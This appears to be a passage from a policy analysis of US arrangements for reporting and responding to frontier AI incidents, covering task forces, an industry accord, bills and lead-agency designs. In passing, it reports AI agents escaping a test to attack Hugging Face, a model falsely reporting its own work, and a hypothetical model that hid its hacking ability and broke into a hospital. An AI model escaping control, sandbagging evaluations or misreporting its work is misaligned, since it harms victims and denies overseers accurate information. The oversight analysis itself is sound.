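None of the four leaders runs an office that tests frontier models or helps the victims of a break-in. Clayton can ask CAISI or CISA for help, and a task force of senior officials does not need its own laboratory. But in June the officials who decided to restrict Anthropic's models gave little attention to the people who had tested the models, and the choice of leaders does nothing to prevent a repeat.

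Ferguson's position could also discourage companies from reporting. If OpenAI found that another of its agents had escaped and told the Force, it would be telling a body whose leaders include the head of an agency that is investigating the company. OpenAI might lose little by volunteering documents, since the FTC can already demand them, but its lawyers would probably want to know first how the Force would share what it learned.

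### What the charter asks for, and what has happened since

Clayton has 120 days, until the first half of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play. Under its charter, the Force must also review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's account.

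The focus on existing powers limits what the review can achieve. The Force could recommend that the FBI pass every report involving an AI agent to CAISI within a day, or that CAISI and the NSA agree on who evaluates a deceptive model. Agencies could do both without a new law. But developers have no federal duty to report dangerous test results because Congress has not created one, and better use of existing powers would not change that. Clayton's wider report on the government's role could still recommend legislation.

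Clayton also has to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*). This wording fits criminal use of a model better than a model misbehaving by itself, but Clayton could use the review of "other incidents" to cover that second case.

Officials expect the Force to rely mainly on industry to manage risk. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and fines those who break them. That body has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without such a law, an AI equivalent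 could only expel a company that ignored its rules.

By 16 October the Force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The same day, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that name CAISI and the NSA security center as the places to send reports. No known law lets the Force punish a company that does not report an incident. The warning may still have some effect because companies remember what Commerce did to Anthropic in June.

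The Justice Department then set up its own task force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October and that the department announced it on 5 November. The task force includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI-related investigation and before they bring charges or settle.

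One function of the Super Intelligence Force is to sort out overlapping investigations, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could have helped in July if, for example, FBI agents in two cities had received reports from two companies attacked by OpenAI's AI agents. But the memorandum is about people who misuse AI, and names foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It does not solve the problem the FBI faced once the intrusion at Hugging Face turned out to be a test that had gone wrong.

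The new task force, which links the FBI to the Force, also absorbed the department's earlier AI task force, apparently the one Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws in court. It is therefore probably now responsible for challenging the only American laws that require developers to report frontier AI incidents.

In the latest known step, members of the Force met on 3 December with the companies that had signed the White House accord. Afterward the White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, which protects bank transfers and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is the closest the Force has come in public to judging a capability finding. The article does not identify the agency that made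 the assessment or describe the evidence.

### What the White House accord requires

Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

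- monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as use, including controls to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

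None of the accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government anything. If an auditor discovers that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, the report goes to the board committee, which can decide whether to call the FBI.

The accord covers a broader subject matter than Lutnick's 2025 list of risks or Executive Order 14409 because it refers to the "alignment" of models, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports about its own work would fall within the first layer. The accord would require that OpenAI's directors be told about such a model, but not that federal officials be told.

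Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting and did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint the auditors and has set no common testing method. A company could therefore choose its auditor, decide which weeks of records to show and still keep its promise. OpenAI limited which weeks of records METR and Redwood Research could see when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

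At the December meeting, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, at least on hiring. The accord's published milestones still don't include a report to a federal agency.

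### Bills to give the work a legal basis

Most congressional proposals for stronger arrangements build on CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write the center's role into law, making it harder for a later administration to close. According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most a House budget rule allowed, after lawmakers had tried for more. Testing would remain voluntary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected the center to keep doing much the same work, "maybe a little bit better".

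The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, Defense or State. Their main argument is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a successful company that its product is dangerous.

This argument has some merit, but Commerce also contains the export-control bureau, the only agency that has forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model. Moving CAISI to the Energy Department would bring it closer to the weapons laboratories but farther from that bureau. Moving it to the Defense Department would be awkward while that department is in a dispute with Anthropic, whose models CAISI needs to test. CAISI had little influence in June despite being in the same department as the export-control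 bureau, so its location may matter less than whether officials have to consult it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more ambitious plan on 4 June, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The draft would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

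Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire an outside auditor to check that they had met the transparency rules. CAISI would license the auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and so would oversee the companies indirectly. Companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Transformer reports that most Democrats found that part too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors began to pursue its provisions in smaller bills.

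One of these is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. It would require model cards (public summaries of what a model can do and how its developer tested it), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would replace differing state rules on these subjects with one national standard.

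Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said this was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Whether the bill would have required a report on the attack depends on how it defines an incident. The sponsors said the bill addresses catastrophic risk. The California, New York and Illinois laws also center on catastrophic risk, and they probably did not cover the attack. When the sponsors announced the bill, they did not name the agency that would receive the reports.

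The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the government much more power. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request. They could not release a model without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The dangers it covers include loss of control and models that deceive their operators, so a developer could not avoid the program by showing that its model was bad at hacking. The bill comes closest of the four to creating a lead agency, since one department would receive and judge the evidence and could keep a model from Americans as well as foreigners.

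| Proposal | Who would examine models | What developers would have to do | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | Nothing new | House committee took it up in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Publish risk assessments; hire an auditor | Discussion draft, partly split into other bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Publish model cards; undergo audits; report incidents | Introduced July 2026 |
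| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Submit to testing before release | Introduced September 2025 |

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) refers to newly elected Democratic majorities, which may make mandatory reporting more likely to pass and any bill that overrides state laws less likely. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. He has rejected calls for new regulation, and Bessent wants the companies to police themselves, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

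### What the British institute shows

Supporters of a stronger CAISI often point to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act would still be less than a quarter of the British budget, while the $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft would slightly exceed it. The staff gap would take longer to close because few people can do the work and AI companies pay them well.

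Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, but the reports may understate its work, because its confidentiality promises and the reported halt to its publishing may have kept some findings from the public.

The British institute also has more influence than CAISI, although neither has regulatory powers and neither can order OpenAI to withdraw a model. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its testers therefore already know the officials who would have to act on an alarming finding.

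CAISI's director, by contrast, held technical meetings with Anthropic in June, after Lutnick had already sent his letter. Congress could match the British budget by passing a law, but it would have more trouble reproducing those relationships, because a president can ignore even a well-funded adviser.

Britain's institute depends on the goodwill of the leading developers for access, and most of them are American. Lutnick's June letter restricted every foreign person's use of Fable 5, which on its face included the British testers who had examined its safeguards. The United States has legal authority over these companies if Congress chooses to use it, so an American institute with the same money and staff could become considerably more powerful.

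### One lead agency

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and entered a hospital's scheduling system, and then finds that the model hid its hacking ability in earlier tests. The developer has a control incident and a misalignment warning, its model may be a covered frontier model, and the hospital has a security breach.

With a single lead agency, the company would make one call. The same team would learn about the break-in and the hidden ability, and could see that the hidden ability makes the break-in much more worrying. The team would also have seen similar cases from other developers. Someone who had already handled three such reports might have told OpenAI to stop its test on 27 June. Congress would know whom to question when the response failed.

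A single lead agency is easy to disable, as the White House showed when it removed Collin Burns from CAISI. If every warning had to go through that office, a president who disliked its findings, or was quarreling with a company, would need to control only one appointment. Under today's untidy arrangements, a developer that gets no answer from CAISI can still try the NSA. The usual objection, that no agency has all the necessary skills, is true but weaker, because a lead agency can borrow experts, as CAISI already does through the TRAINS Taskforce.

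A lead agency might also have to investigate its own mistakes. In aviation, one federal body regulates airlines and another investigates crashes, because a crash may show that the regulator missed something. If CAISI tested a model, found nothing wrong and then led the inquiry after the model attacked a hospital, it would have a reason to blame the hospital's security instead of its own testing.

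A lead agency also needs some power over developers, or it could do little more than take calls. In November, experts advising California's governor recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The White House has not proposed giving a federal agency similar power.

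### A coordinator over existing agencies

Clayton's Force is the closest example of the second design. In the Saturday case, the coordinator would bring the agencies together and settle any argument about who goes first. CISA would help the hospital, CAISI would ask for the model, and the NSA would assess the model's hacking ability.

The president can set up a coordinator without Congress, which is a large advantage because Congress has passed no legislation on the issue. Trump stated in Executive Order 14409 that advanced AI requires "coordinated action across executive departments and agencies", and a coordinator is the natural way to achieve that. A coordinator close to the president can also resolve disputes that an office inside Commerce could not, such as the reported clash between Bessent and Cairncross over the Treasury's role in the response to Mythos.

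A coordinator can only combine the powers that agencies already have, and the most serious gaps are in what those powers don't cover. If a developer refuses to share a model, five agencies together can ask for it more persuasively than one, but they still cannot require it, except perhaps through the FBI if a crime is likely. Clayton's authority also depends on his standing with Trump, which could change suddenly. Placing the coordinator in the White House also makes it easier for influence to replace procedure. A company with the access that Amazon had in June would probably find it much easier to reach the head of the Force than a graduate student who had found the same flaw in a model.

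Another problem is that the Force may be temporary. Its charter allows the president to extend it or transfer its work to an agency. A transfer would turn the second design into the first, so the choice of agency could be the most important decision the Force makes.

### A lead that depends on the type of incident

The third design extends the 2016 directive on cyber incidents, which divides the response between the FBI and CISA. The FBI would lead when people use a model to attack someone, the Energy Department when a model reveals nuclear secrets, and the NSA when an unreleased model is dangerously good at hacking. CAISI would lead on control incidents and misalignment warnings, with CISA helping any victims.

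This arrangement puts the people who understand the evidence in charge of it. It also needs the least reorganization, since every agency on the list already does something close to its assigned job. Biology would remain a problem because at least six bodies share responsibility for it, but the president could name one of them to lead in a single order.

Responders may not know on the first day what type of incident they face. Hugging Face reported an intruder, and four days passed between its public disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Under this design, the FBI would have led for that period and then handed the case to CAISI, just as the most important evidence was appearing in OpenAI's logs. In the Saturday case, the break-in at the hospital points to CISA, the hidden ability to the NSA, and the deception to CAISI. Each agency could reasonably claim the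 lead or leave it to the others. A developer could also describe an event so that it went to the least demanding agency.

A single place to report would remove much of this difficulty. CAISI could receive every report first and keep responsibility until another agency formally accepted it, so someone would be in charge of each warning even while agencies disputed its category. The developer would not have to choose a category, and the FBI would still investigate crimes. The 2016 directive already requires agencies to share news of a cyber incident quickly, so the president could order a similar rule for AI warnings without waiting for Congress.

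This seems the most promising of the three designs, but CAISI has a small staff and would need people on duty at weekends. Congress would also have to require developers to make the first call. Otherwise, the developer in the Saturday case could repair the hospital's system and retrain the model without reporting anything, and the arrangement would work well only for companies that already wanted help.
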